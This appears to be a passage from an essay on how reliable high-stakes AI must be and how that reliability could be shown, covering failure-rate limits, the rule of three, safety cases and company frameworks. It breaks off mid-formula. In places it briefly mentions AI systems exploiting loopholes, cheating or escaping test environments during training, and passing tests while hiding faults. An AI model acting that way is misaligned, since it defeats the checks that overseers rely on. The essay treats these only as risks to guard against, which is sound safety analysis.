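"One in a billion" sounds extremely safe, but it depends on the unit. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, considers an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions. The time between failures is

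$$\frac{10^9}{1{,}000 \times 86{,}400} \approx 11.6 \text{ days},$$

so the AI fails about 31 times a year. It makes 3.6 million decisions an hour, so to match the aviation limit it could fail only once in 3.6 quadrillion decisions.

Yao treats all of these failures as catastrophic, which is too pessimistic. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions a second, most of them are tiny, and it can often correct a bad decision with the next one, as a driver can.

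The number of copies matters just as much. An airline can't copy its best pilot, but a developer can run a million copies of an AI at once:

| Failure rate | Time between failures, one copy | Time between failures, a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion decisions, at 1,000 a second | 11.6 days | 1 second |
| One in a billion hours | 114,000 years | 42 days |
| One in a billion years | 1 billion years | 1,000 years |

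The most useful figure for the people an AI might kill is the yearly chance that at least one of its copies makes a fatal mistake. This figure is also harder to manipulate than the failure rate per decision, which a developer could halve without making anybody safer by counting each decision as two.

The limit also depends on which accidents it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once set separate limits of about 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulators replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which allows about the same total risk. Similarly, if an AI could cause a disaster in 100 ways, and a regulator allowed each a 1 in a million chance a year, the total chance would be about 1 in 10,000 a year.

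### Is extinction just 8 billion deaths?

Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. That is 8,000 expected deaths a year, less than a quarter of the number who died on US roads in 2025. Each person's risk is 1 in a million a year, the most that British nuclear regulators consider broadly acceptable. But the AI's risk of killing everyone is 8 million times too high under the curve with *α* = 1.

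Under a limit on individual risk, this AI counts the same as one that kills 8,000 people scattered around the world every year. The expected deaths are also the same, but most people would regard the possibility of extinction as worse.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. If 100 million people a year would otherwise be born for another million years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion births. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million future lives, far more than the 8,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today.

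Many philosophers reject this calculation because someone who is never born can't be harmed. It also gives enormous weight to tiny risks, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would count as 100 expected deaths.

Other reasons to think extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths are less controversial. Nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or compensate anyone for it, and extinction would end everything that people alive today hope will outlast them. So 8,000 is best treated as a minimum.

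We should also consider the risks the AI reduces. If it adds a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction but lowers the yearly risk of extinction from pandemics from 3 in a million to 1 in a million, humanity is safer with it. However, nobody can measure such small risks directly, and a developer would have an incentive to overestimate the benefit.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

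Most AI developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have to add safeguards. For example, a developer might require more protection once a model can give a novice real help with making a biological weapon. Most don't set risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a given harm.

Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds in principle because these thresholds directly concern the harm society cares about. With them, a company can compare cyberattacks with biological weapons on a single scale and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A regulator who sets a risk threshold doesn't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

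Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Serious AI accidents have been too rare to provide much data, and experts can't assign probabilities to dangers they haven't thought of. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to ask different experts about each step of a possible disaster, so that none of them controls the final figure.

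Choosing the limit also involves hard moral judgments, such as how much to value future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model, which seems right. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk estimates should, for now, inform decisions but not settle them.

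A dam shows how a company or regulator could work backwards from a risk threshold. Suppose an AI controls the gates above a town of 10,000 people, and a regulator allows a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of destroying the town. An extreme flood comes once a century, and human operators would catch half of the AI's fatal errors. If the AI can only destroy the town during such a flood, its highest acceptable error rate per flood is

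$$\frac{10^{-7}}{0.01 \times 0.5} = 2 \times 10^{-5},$$

or one fatal error in 50,000 extreme floods. If the floods really come twice as often, the AI has to be twice as reliable. Nobody has a record of 50,000 such floods to test it on.

ONR's draft sensibly suggests that inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself when the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. For the dam, that would mean asking how many people the AI could kill if it were wrong, and perhaps limiting how far it can open the gates.

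Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability thresholds mostly show that a harm is possible and often leave out how likely it is. The likelihood also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to attack. They add that these thresholds work poorly for harms that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

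Capability thresholds are even less suited to honest mistakes, because the number of people an AI could kill by mistake depends mainly on what it controls. A mediocre AI that falls below every capability threshold could still flood a town and kill many people if someone put it in charge of a dam.

Many companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds to a baseline. This can be reasonable, and European transport regulators use a similar principle when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

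If the baseline moves with each release, a large increase in risk can go unnoticed. Suppose the rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the one before. After 10 releases the risk could be 2.6 times as high as at the start, and after 25 releases almost 11 times, even though every model met the rule. Koessler and colleagues also point out that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A fixed limit on total risk would avoid both problems.

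### Is the required failure rate impossible to reach?

Yao argues that machine learning can't make a powerful AI as safe as it would need to be. As AI becomes more capable, its failures can do more damage, so the error rate society will tolerate falls toward zero. Yao presents several theorems that are supposed to show that developers can't find, check or train a system that safe.

The first part is reasonable up to a point, since F-N curves have the same shape. But the acceptable rate falls to zero only if the possible damage grows without limit. An accident can't kill more people than there are, so on the curve with *α* = 1 the acceptable rate never falls below 1 in 8 trillion a year, though that is extremely strict. Yao also doesn't derive the figure of one in a billion, but only asserts that society will demand it.

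The theorem about checking depends on a much stronger premise, that an AI counts as safe only if somebody has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on *any* possible input. Aviation regulators instead limit the average probability of failure. Yao replies that a capable AI with the wrong goals would seek out the rare cases where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about such an AI, but a well-intentioned AI isn't looking for those cases, even if it sometimes finds one by accident.

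The proof also covers less than Yao claims. It turns the safety check into the logic problem of deciding whether a formula is true for every combination of *m* yes-or-no variables. No known method solves all such problems quickly. But the proof only applies to error limits below $2^{-m}$, which means that not even one of the possible inputs can be bad.

For a limit of one in a billion, the proof only works if *m*, the number of bits in the AI's input, is at most 29. There are then about 537 million possible inputs, and an ordinary computer could test them all. If the input has 1,000 bits, the proof only covers limits below about 1 in $10^{301}$. So the proof stops covering a limit of one in a billion as the AI gets more complex, which is the opposite of what Yao says. Testers can estimate an average error rate of one in a billion from a random sample of inputs, although the sample would have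 to contain billions of them.

According to another theorem, safe systems make up exactly zero percent of the possible ones, so training would never find one. But the proof assumes that each neural network has a safety margin that changes continuously with the network's parameters. A network with more than the required margin would then stay safe after any small enough change, just as someone two meters from a cliff edge is still more than a meter away after a small step. That network is therefore surrounded by a region of other safe networks.

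Yao's own experiment produced some acceptable systems by chance. Of 50,000 simple systems chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, which is a lax limit.

In a further calculation, Yao assumes that only one pattern of behavior is safe. If a system answers yes or no to ten questions, there are 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and only one would be safe under this assumption. But if only one question has a dangerous answer, half of the patterns are safe. Even if safe systems were rare, developers don't choose systems at random, so rarity alone wouldn't show that they are unlikely to build a safe one.

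Yao is right that learning about rare disasters from examples is hard. If a kind of disaster happens once in a million cases, a developer needs about a million cases to expect to see it once. Nobody can list every hazard an AI might meet in the open world, either. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that going from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes a massive increase in rigor and evidence. This conclusion is more modest and much easier to defend than the claim that AI can't reach that level.

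### What the rules for AI require

As of early December 2026, none of the main rules written for AI sets a maximum probability of a fatal mistake.

The closest thing to a required failure rate for AI is probably the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires developers to apply criteria for which risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests miss something or a safeguard fails. But developers choose the criteria, and they can express their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies often leave out the safety margin.

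The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes some medical and infrastructure uses. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" by the provider, in wording that Koessler and colleagues quote. Neither phrase includes a number. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

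AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord is voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments Reuters described don't include a failure rate, though the standards could.

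Companies do specify in numbers how much harm counts as a disaster. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the EU code and a California law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first document sets no acceptable probability for an incident that kills 50 people. The company uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, though it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed one when it couldn't rule this out.

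The *Frontier Governance Framework* currently addresses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and weapons such as biological or nuclear ones. If an obedient AI opened the wrong dam gate, the accident wouldn't clearly fall under any of them, even if it killed far more than 50 people.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared standards for the AI industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in a short commentary, also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than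 people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits.

The proposal mentions perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity normally measures how well a language model predicts text, so a limit on it would restrict what AI can do without setting a limit on how often it may kill people. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is fair for the first principle, since companies can always raise a limit that evolves. The second principle could be a real restriction, but only if somebody decides what counts as sufficient.

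An AI may still have to meet a numerical limit, depending on where it is used. The FAA's rule covers almost any equipment on an airliner, so an AI that could crash the plane by moving its tail would have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard. If a government used the same AI to plan its response to an epidemic, a mistake could kill far more people than an airliner can carry, but none of these rules would limit its failure rate.

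## How could anyone show that an AI is reliable enough?

If a government set a limit for the AI that plans its response to an epidemic, or the one that controls the dam, somebody would have to show that the AI met it. The obvious method is to run the AI many times and count the failures, but checking a very low limit this way takes an enormous number of trials.

### The rule of three

Imagine that an AI gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the one that makes this chance 5%:

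$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. This result is called the rule of three. After 3,000 faultless trials we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, meaning that an AI that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

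The limit for catastrophic failures on airliners is roughly one in a billion hours. To show that a machine fails less often than that, we would need to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one machine. The AI at the dam could make at most one fatal error in 50,000 extreme floods, so to show that it is reliable enough, we would need to see it handle 150,000 of them without one. At one flood a century, this would take 15 million years.

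Less demanding claims can be tested in practice. An ambulance service that handles 100,000 calls a year could show that its AI makes fewer than one fatal error in 50,000 calls if the AI made none in a year and a half. But an AI that only just met this limit would have a 5% chance of passing the test. One that made a tenth as many fatal errors would have a 74% chance, so a developer has to build an AI much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

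Developers can also pass by luck if they test enough versions. If a company tests 20 versions that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean record. A regulator who saw only that record would be badly misled about that version's reliability.

### Running many copies

AI developers have a big advantage over aircraft makers because copies of an AI are cheap. A million copies running at once would complete 3 billion hours of testing in 125 days. The dam's owners could simulate 150,000 floods in about a day on 1,000 computers if each simulation took ten minutes.

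This helps only if the trials represent real use. If a test leaves out a share *q* of the situations the AI will meet, then

$$\text{real failure rate} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{tested}} + q\,p_{\text{untested}}.$$

Suppose the test leaves out 1% of real situations, and the AI fails in a tenth of those. Its real failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, even if it passed 3 billion trials in the situations the test covers. Running the same test for longer wouldn't reveal these failures. At the dam, the missing 1% might be floods that carry fallen trees into the gates, which nobody thought to simulate.

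The trials also have to be independent. If a million copies each work through the same 1,000 old hospital cases, the result is much closer to 1,000 trials than to a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. An AGI would move between environments much more often than an operating system does.

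Somebody also has to check the answers. If a doctor needs five minutes to judge each dose an AI recommends, checking 150,000 doses would take 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. A second AI could check them much faster, but then the result would depend on how reliable the second AI was.

### Finding and fixing faults

Most developers fix each fault they find. In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that how quickly software improves through these fixes is little help in predicting the reliability of the final version.

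If a system may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, it can fail no more than once in ten billion hours on average, a standard ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. A single copy that just met this standard would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure among them would still take about 114 years on average. If the system handles ten inputs a second, it can fail on no more than about three inputs in a quadrillion.

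They then used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from a program one at a time. After six repairs, its failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the researchers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because by then the program would almost never fail.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns when testing a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explain that the faults which cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error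 only once in 5,000 years of running.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Developers have to run the program for a long time again to be confident that it hasn't, so a cautious tester restarts the count after every repair. This is a serious problem for AI because retraining, which Pan and colleagues treat as a kind of repair, can change behavior unrelated to the original fault. They would also treat each lasting change that a self-improving AI makes to itself as a repair, so an AI that updated itself every night would never accumulate more than a day of evidence about its current version.

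Butler and Finelli did find an encouraging exception for systems that make few decisions. Such a system has few chances to fail, and testers may be able to run through its decisions quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, so testing time would fall by less than this. But an AI that makes one important decision a day is much easier to test than one that adjusts an airplane's tail ten times a second.

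Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers had no way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software, even by combining several kinds of evidence. They didn't think the requirement was unreasonable. Even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a later international standard for safety equipment, recommends statistical testing but recognizes that extreme reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

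### A public limit and a statistical test

The rules for AI have a more basic gap, since they don't state what failure rate a developer would have to demonstrate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage procedure. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, *δ*, and the range of conditions in which the AI must meet it. Then the developer or an outside body samples the AI's behavior in those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The AI is certified only if this bound is no higher than *δ*.

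This proposal sensibly requires the authority to make the moral judgment publicly, before anyone knows the result. Inspectors need only the AI's inputs and outputs to run the test, and anybody who repeats it can challenge the certificate.

The statistical part uses existing tools called RoMA and gRoMA. In Levy and Perl's example, a car's emergency braking system uses a neural network to recognize pedestrians. The procedure works like this:

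1. Take an image that the network correctly recognizes as a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered versions, with changes such as glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise.
3. For each version, record how much confidence the network gives to its favorite wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, try a mathematical transformation that may make them fit.
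5. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a failure.
6. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The fifth step allows RoMA to estimate the rate of failures that nobody has observed. Suppose the wrong answer's score averages 0.2 over 1,000 altered images, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails if the score passes 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score would pass it about once in a billion times. The tester has apparently measured a one-in-a-billion failure rate with 1,000 images.

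But the tester measured only the middle of the curve and assumed the shape of the rest. If one altered image in 10,000 contains a reflection that completely fools the network, the true failure rate is 100,000 times higher than the estimate. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 images contains that reflection, and the scores would then look normal.

RoMA has done well at measuring moderate failure rates. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. With language models, spelling errors often produced scores that weren't normally distributed, which invalidates the formal guarantee. In one such test, RoMA still estimated that a model would handle 94.44% of the misspellings correctly, and the true figure was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a failure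 rate of one in a billion.

The margin for sampling error is also a problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. To get the margin down to *t* with 99% confidence, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}$$

images. For a margin of one in a billion, that is 2.3 quintillion images. A computer that checked a million a second would take about 73,000 years. For a margin of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs only 2.3 million images, so the method is practical for modest claims.

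Such a certificate would also cover less than its name suggests. The test begins with images the network already gets right, so it measures whether those answers stay correct under small disturbances. A pedestrian the network never recognizes isn't in the sample. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate doesn't apply to unfamiliar situations, and that a badly chosen range of conditions could leave out the real dangers. They present the braking system as a demonstration of the procedure and report no measured failure rate for it.

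I think a regulator should adopt the first stage whether or not it adopts the second. A public limit makes it obvious when the evidence falls short, and a developer could use a different kind of evidence to show that it meets the limit.

### Failures too rare to observe

Testers can do better than wait for a rare failure if they know what causes it. Levy and Perl suggest dividing the acceptable risk into a budget, with a share for each dangerous condition. The total risk is then roughly

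$$\sum_i \omega_i \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } i),$$

where $\omega_i$ is how often condition *i* occurs.

Suppose low sun blinds the braking camera for one hour in every 10,000, and the authority allows one failure from this cause in a billion hours of driving. The system can then fail once in 100,000 hours of low sun. Testers who recreate low sun in a simulator or on a test track need 300,000 hours without a failure, instead of 3 billion hours of ordinary driving. A hundred test rigs could finish in about four months.

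The shorter test depends on knowing how often low sun occurs. If low sun is really ten times more common than we assumed, the car is allowed only a tenth of the failure rate in those conditions, and the test has to be ten times as long. The sum also includes no risk from conditions that nobody listed. We can use this method to show that an AI copes with known dangers, but we learn little about the total risk unless the list is nearly complete.

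The other approach is to extrapolate. Testers measure how close an AI comes to failing in ordinary cases, then fit a curve to predict how often it will fail. RoMA does this, and predicting a program's future bugs from its past ones is a different kind of extrapolation. Near misses are valuable evidence, and they are far more common than disasters. Extrapolating from a thousand cases to ten thousand may be quite safe, especially if the testers later check the prediction against the ten thousand. Extrapolating to a billion works only if failures have the same cause across the whole range, and the worst failures often have a different cause. For example, a curve fitted to MCAS's normal flights would not have accounted for a faulty sensor.

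### Understanding in place of counting

Engineers show that a bridge is safe by using what they know about steel to calculate the load it will bear, not by driving 3 billion trucks over it. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes how this works for equipment that has to succeed the first time. Byrnes spent several years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of a NASA probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere.

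Such engineers first specify exactly what the device must do and the conditions it must survive. They build a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts, including how often each part will fail. Then they test the model as much as the device. If the model predicts that a beam will bend 12 millimeters under a certain load and it bends 15, the beam may be strong enough to pass, but the engineers know they don't understand it. They look for the reason before they trust any prediction about heavier loads.

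This kind of evidence can cover far more situations than counting can, because a well-tested model applies to conditions that nobody has been able to try. Byrnes's colleagues couldn't test their instrument in the solar atmosphere beforehand, but it worked. Reliability also takes careful assembly, people who care about getting things right when nobody is watching, and an organization that investigates its near misses.

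Byrnes argues that none of this obviously transfers to an AGI, because nobody can write down what the AGI is supposed to do. He imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him a specification for running a modern cloud computing business, since no such business existed. The AGI would be valuable because it worked out things its makers couldn't have specified.

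Byrnes was partly replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who takes the opposite view. Achiam wrote in 2021 that people worried about extinction from AI were making a very dumb mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other fields. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, of how AI should behave in different applications and what error rates are acceptable.

In the comments on the essay, one reader broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI but said the view may seem counterintuitive because AI companies already write long and growing specifications for their chatbots, covering matters such as medical advice. Other readers came closer to Achiam's position. One said that people already know many things an AGI must not do, and that the law is a fairly detailed list of them. Another recommended the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, which start from the outcome to prevent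 and work back to the states that make it possible. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, engineers treat "outside in a thunderstorm" as a state to avoid, and they needn't specify everything else the device does.

Byrnes answers that a smart AGI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions if it followed only the letter of the rules, and that if it followed their spirit, a 300-page list would be no better than one line telling it not to do bad things.

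This answer works for an AGI that wants to get around its rules, but not for one that means well. A new nurse who would never deliberately hurt a patient still benefits from a list of drugs that are dangerous together. Similarly, a long specification would give a well-intentioned AI the information it needs about what people consider harmful and where others have gone wrong, so that it can avoid honest mistakes. Testers could also use the specification to decide what counts as a failure.

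Another reader suggested starting with narrow tasks, such as getting a language model to resist certain attacks in a single response 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to designing a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometers an hour. The car might be extremely reliable there and useless at high speed in cold rain. He thinks language models can be made very reliable in specific situations but are not yet robust, because people can still trick them into breaking their rules and they sometimes behave strangely in unusual conditions.

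Another objection was that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from each small step. Byrnes replied that the last step may still be unlike the others. If you fear that a nuclear bomb will set fire to the atmosphere, testing one at a tenth of the power and then at a fifth doesn't make the full-sized test safe.

I think Byrnes and Achiam are right about different kinds of AI. A hospital can say quite precisely what an AI that sets doses of one drug should do, and it can restrict the AI to patients like those in the tests. Achiam's hundreds of pages would be useful there. Nobody can specify and restrict an AGI in this way if it runs a company or plans a response to a new disease. Byrnes thinks such cases still require rigor. He thinks engineers will need an equally deep understanding of the AGI's motives or dispositions, and admits he doesn't know how to get it.

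To rule out honest mistakes, the engineers would also need to know what the AGI believes and how it fills the gaps in its information.

### Why neural networks are hard to vouch for

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of American experts, explains why this kind of engineering is hard to apply to a neural network. The network's answers are always approximate, and statistical guarantees about its errors depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice. It can't be trusted on inputs unlike its training data, and it has trouble recognizing such inputs. Inspectors can't find gaps by reading its millions or billions of parameters the way they would read a circuit diagram. Someone can also make it fail by changing an image in ways that people don't notice.

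The committee compares a 5% error rate, once an excellent result on a well-known image-recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety engineers expect of critical software. It considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a car's cameras capture a pedestrian in many images, and misreading one needn't cause a crash. Today's networks are also better, but no plausible improvement in accuracy on ordinary images comes near a factor of 50 million.

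Part of the gap comes from the two professions' different goals. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, the committee's chair, adds that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate until they can make it safe, while machine learning researchers want one model that works everywhere. An AGI is the extreme case of a model meant to work everywhere, so it is about the hardest system a safety engineer could be asked to approve.

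The committee's main remedy is to have the system around the network detect when the network's output is uncertain and do something safer. For example, a self-driving car that can't identify an object would slow down and take more pictures. The network can then misidentify objects fairly often, provided the developer can show that the car nearly always detects the problem in time. This is more realistic than expecting the network to be right, but it depends on detecting unfamiliar situations, which the committee lists among the unsolved problems.

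### How a safety case works

In practice, the evidence that a high-stakes AI is reliable enough will be a mixture of tests, calculations, past records and expert judgment. A safety case brings this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to stand up to criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

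Suppose a hospital wants to show that an AI which sets doses of a certain drug will kill no more than one patient in a million doses. Its safety case might rest on four claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An overdose kills only patients with weak kidneys, who receive at most 1 in 100 of the doses | Medical studies and the ward's records |
| The AI gives these patients an overdose at most once in 10,000 doses | It set doses for 30,000 past cases with weak kidneys and made no overdose |
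| Future patients will resemble those in the past cases | They come from the same hospital, with a similar mix of ages and illnesses |
| The AI in use is the one the hospital tested | The hospital blocks updates until it has repeated the test |

The second claim follows from the rule of three. If all four claims are true, the risk per dose is at most 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million.

A critic then notices that the past records contain each patient's weight after the nurses had corrected any errors. In real use, the AI will see the weight as somebody first typed it, sometimes in pounds instead of kilograms. The third claim is therefore false, and the 30,000 faultless cases no longer support the conclusion. The hospital would have to collect the uncorrected entries and test the AI again.

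A good safety case makes this kind of criticism easy. If Boeing had published one for MCAS, "pilots will respond within three seconds" would have appeared as a claim that needed evidence, and any experienced pilot could have challenged it. But a safety case can't make up for missing evidence, and people who want a system approved may write a persuasive argument around a weak assumption.

The chance that the argument itself is wrong also limits how low a risk it can establish. Suppose we are 95% sure that the hospital's case is sound, but if it isn't, the AI might kill one patient in every 1,000 doses. The overall risk is then about

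$$0.95 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{20{,}000},$$

which is 50 times the limit. Almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt. To support a claim of one in a billion, we would have to be extraordinarily sure of every assumption, and people are rarely that sure of anything complicated. The hospital could make faster progress by reducing the damage that a wrong assumption can do, for example by starting with a few patients under close observation.

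### What AI companies offer

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published on September 28, 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", which it is working toward but hasn't reached. It acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

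*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety. The training team writes a case that a run is safe. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. The company should also be ready to pause all affected runs if a new discovery undermines the case.

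The dissenting report and the individual vetoes are strengths, since one unconvinced person can stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. The guidelines also concern what might go wrong during training, such as an AI that learns to cheat or escapes its test environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, extends the safeguards to released models, where it describes protection against misuse and misalignment. A well-meaning AI that reads pounds as kilograms is neither misused nor misaligned, so a hospital would still need its own safety case for the dosing AI.

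A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil published a much harsher assessment, MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, in December 2025. It gives the engineer's own views, which aren't necessarily MIRI's. Engineers in mature industries report the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains after all precautions. In a well-run refinery, the highest risk managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of killing one person. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

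The engineer compares this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. The engineer says a mature industry that took such an estimate seriously would stop work at once, and wouldn't begin an operation it couldn't show was safe.

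The comparison is loose, as the engineer partly concedes. The survey covered the whole field over an unspecified period, while refineries assess one hazard for one year. Compton's colleagues could calculate their answer from known physics, whereas the survey collected opinions. Its figure also includes deaths from hostile AI, which the engineer mostly has in mind, so it doesn't estimate the risk from honest mistakes alone. But none of this excuses companies from publishing their own estimates. A company that thinks 5% is far too high could publish its figure and reasons so that others can check them for mistakes.

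Engineers' distinction between evident and hidden failures applies more directly to a well-intentioned AI. A flat tire on a moving car is an evident failure because the driver notices immediately, while a flat spare is a hidden one because nobody notices until they need it. Developers can accidentally turn evident failures into hidden ones by training an AI to pass the tests that reveal its faults. The AI may then pass every test and still have the fault, and the rule of three would give a reassuringly low limit on how often it fails tests, not on how often it fails in use.

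If the AI at the dam misunderstands extreme floods, the fault could stay hidden for decades. The AI would handle ordinary rain perfectly, and its operators would trust it more after every quiet year. They could look for the fault by testing the AI on invented floods that were kept out of its training, while people control the gates. People who didn't help design the AI should invent some of these floods, since its designers have probably already tested the ones they thought of.

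## Does a check by a person or a second AI make a decision safe enough?

The dam's owners might require an operator to approve every order to open the gates. A check like this is the usual answer when nobody can show that an AI is reliable enough, because the AI no longer has to be right every time. But it still has to ask for a check whenever it might be wrong, and the checker has to notice any mistake.

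### When should an AI hand over a decision?

An AI should hand over a decision when the probability that it is wrong, times the loss from a mistake, exceeds the cost of a review:

$$(1-p) \times L > c,$$

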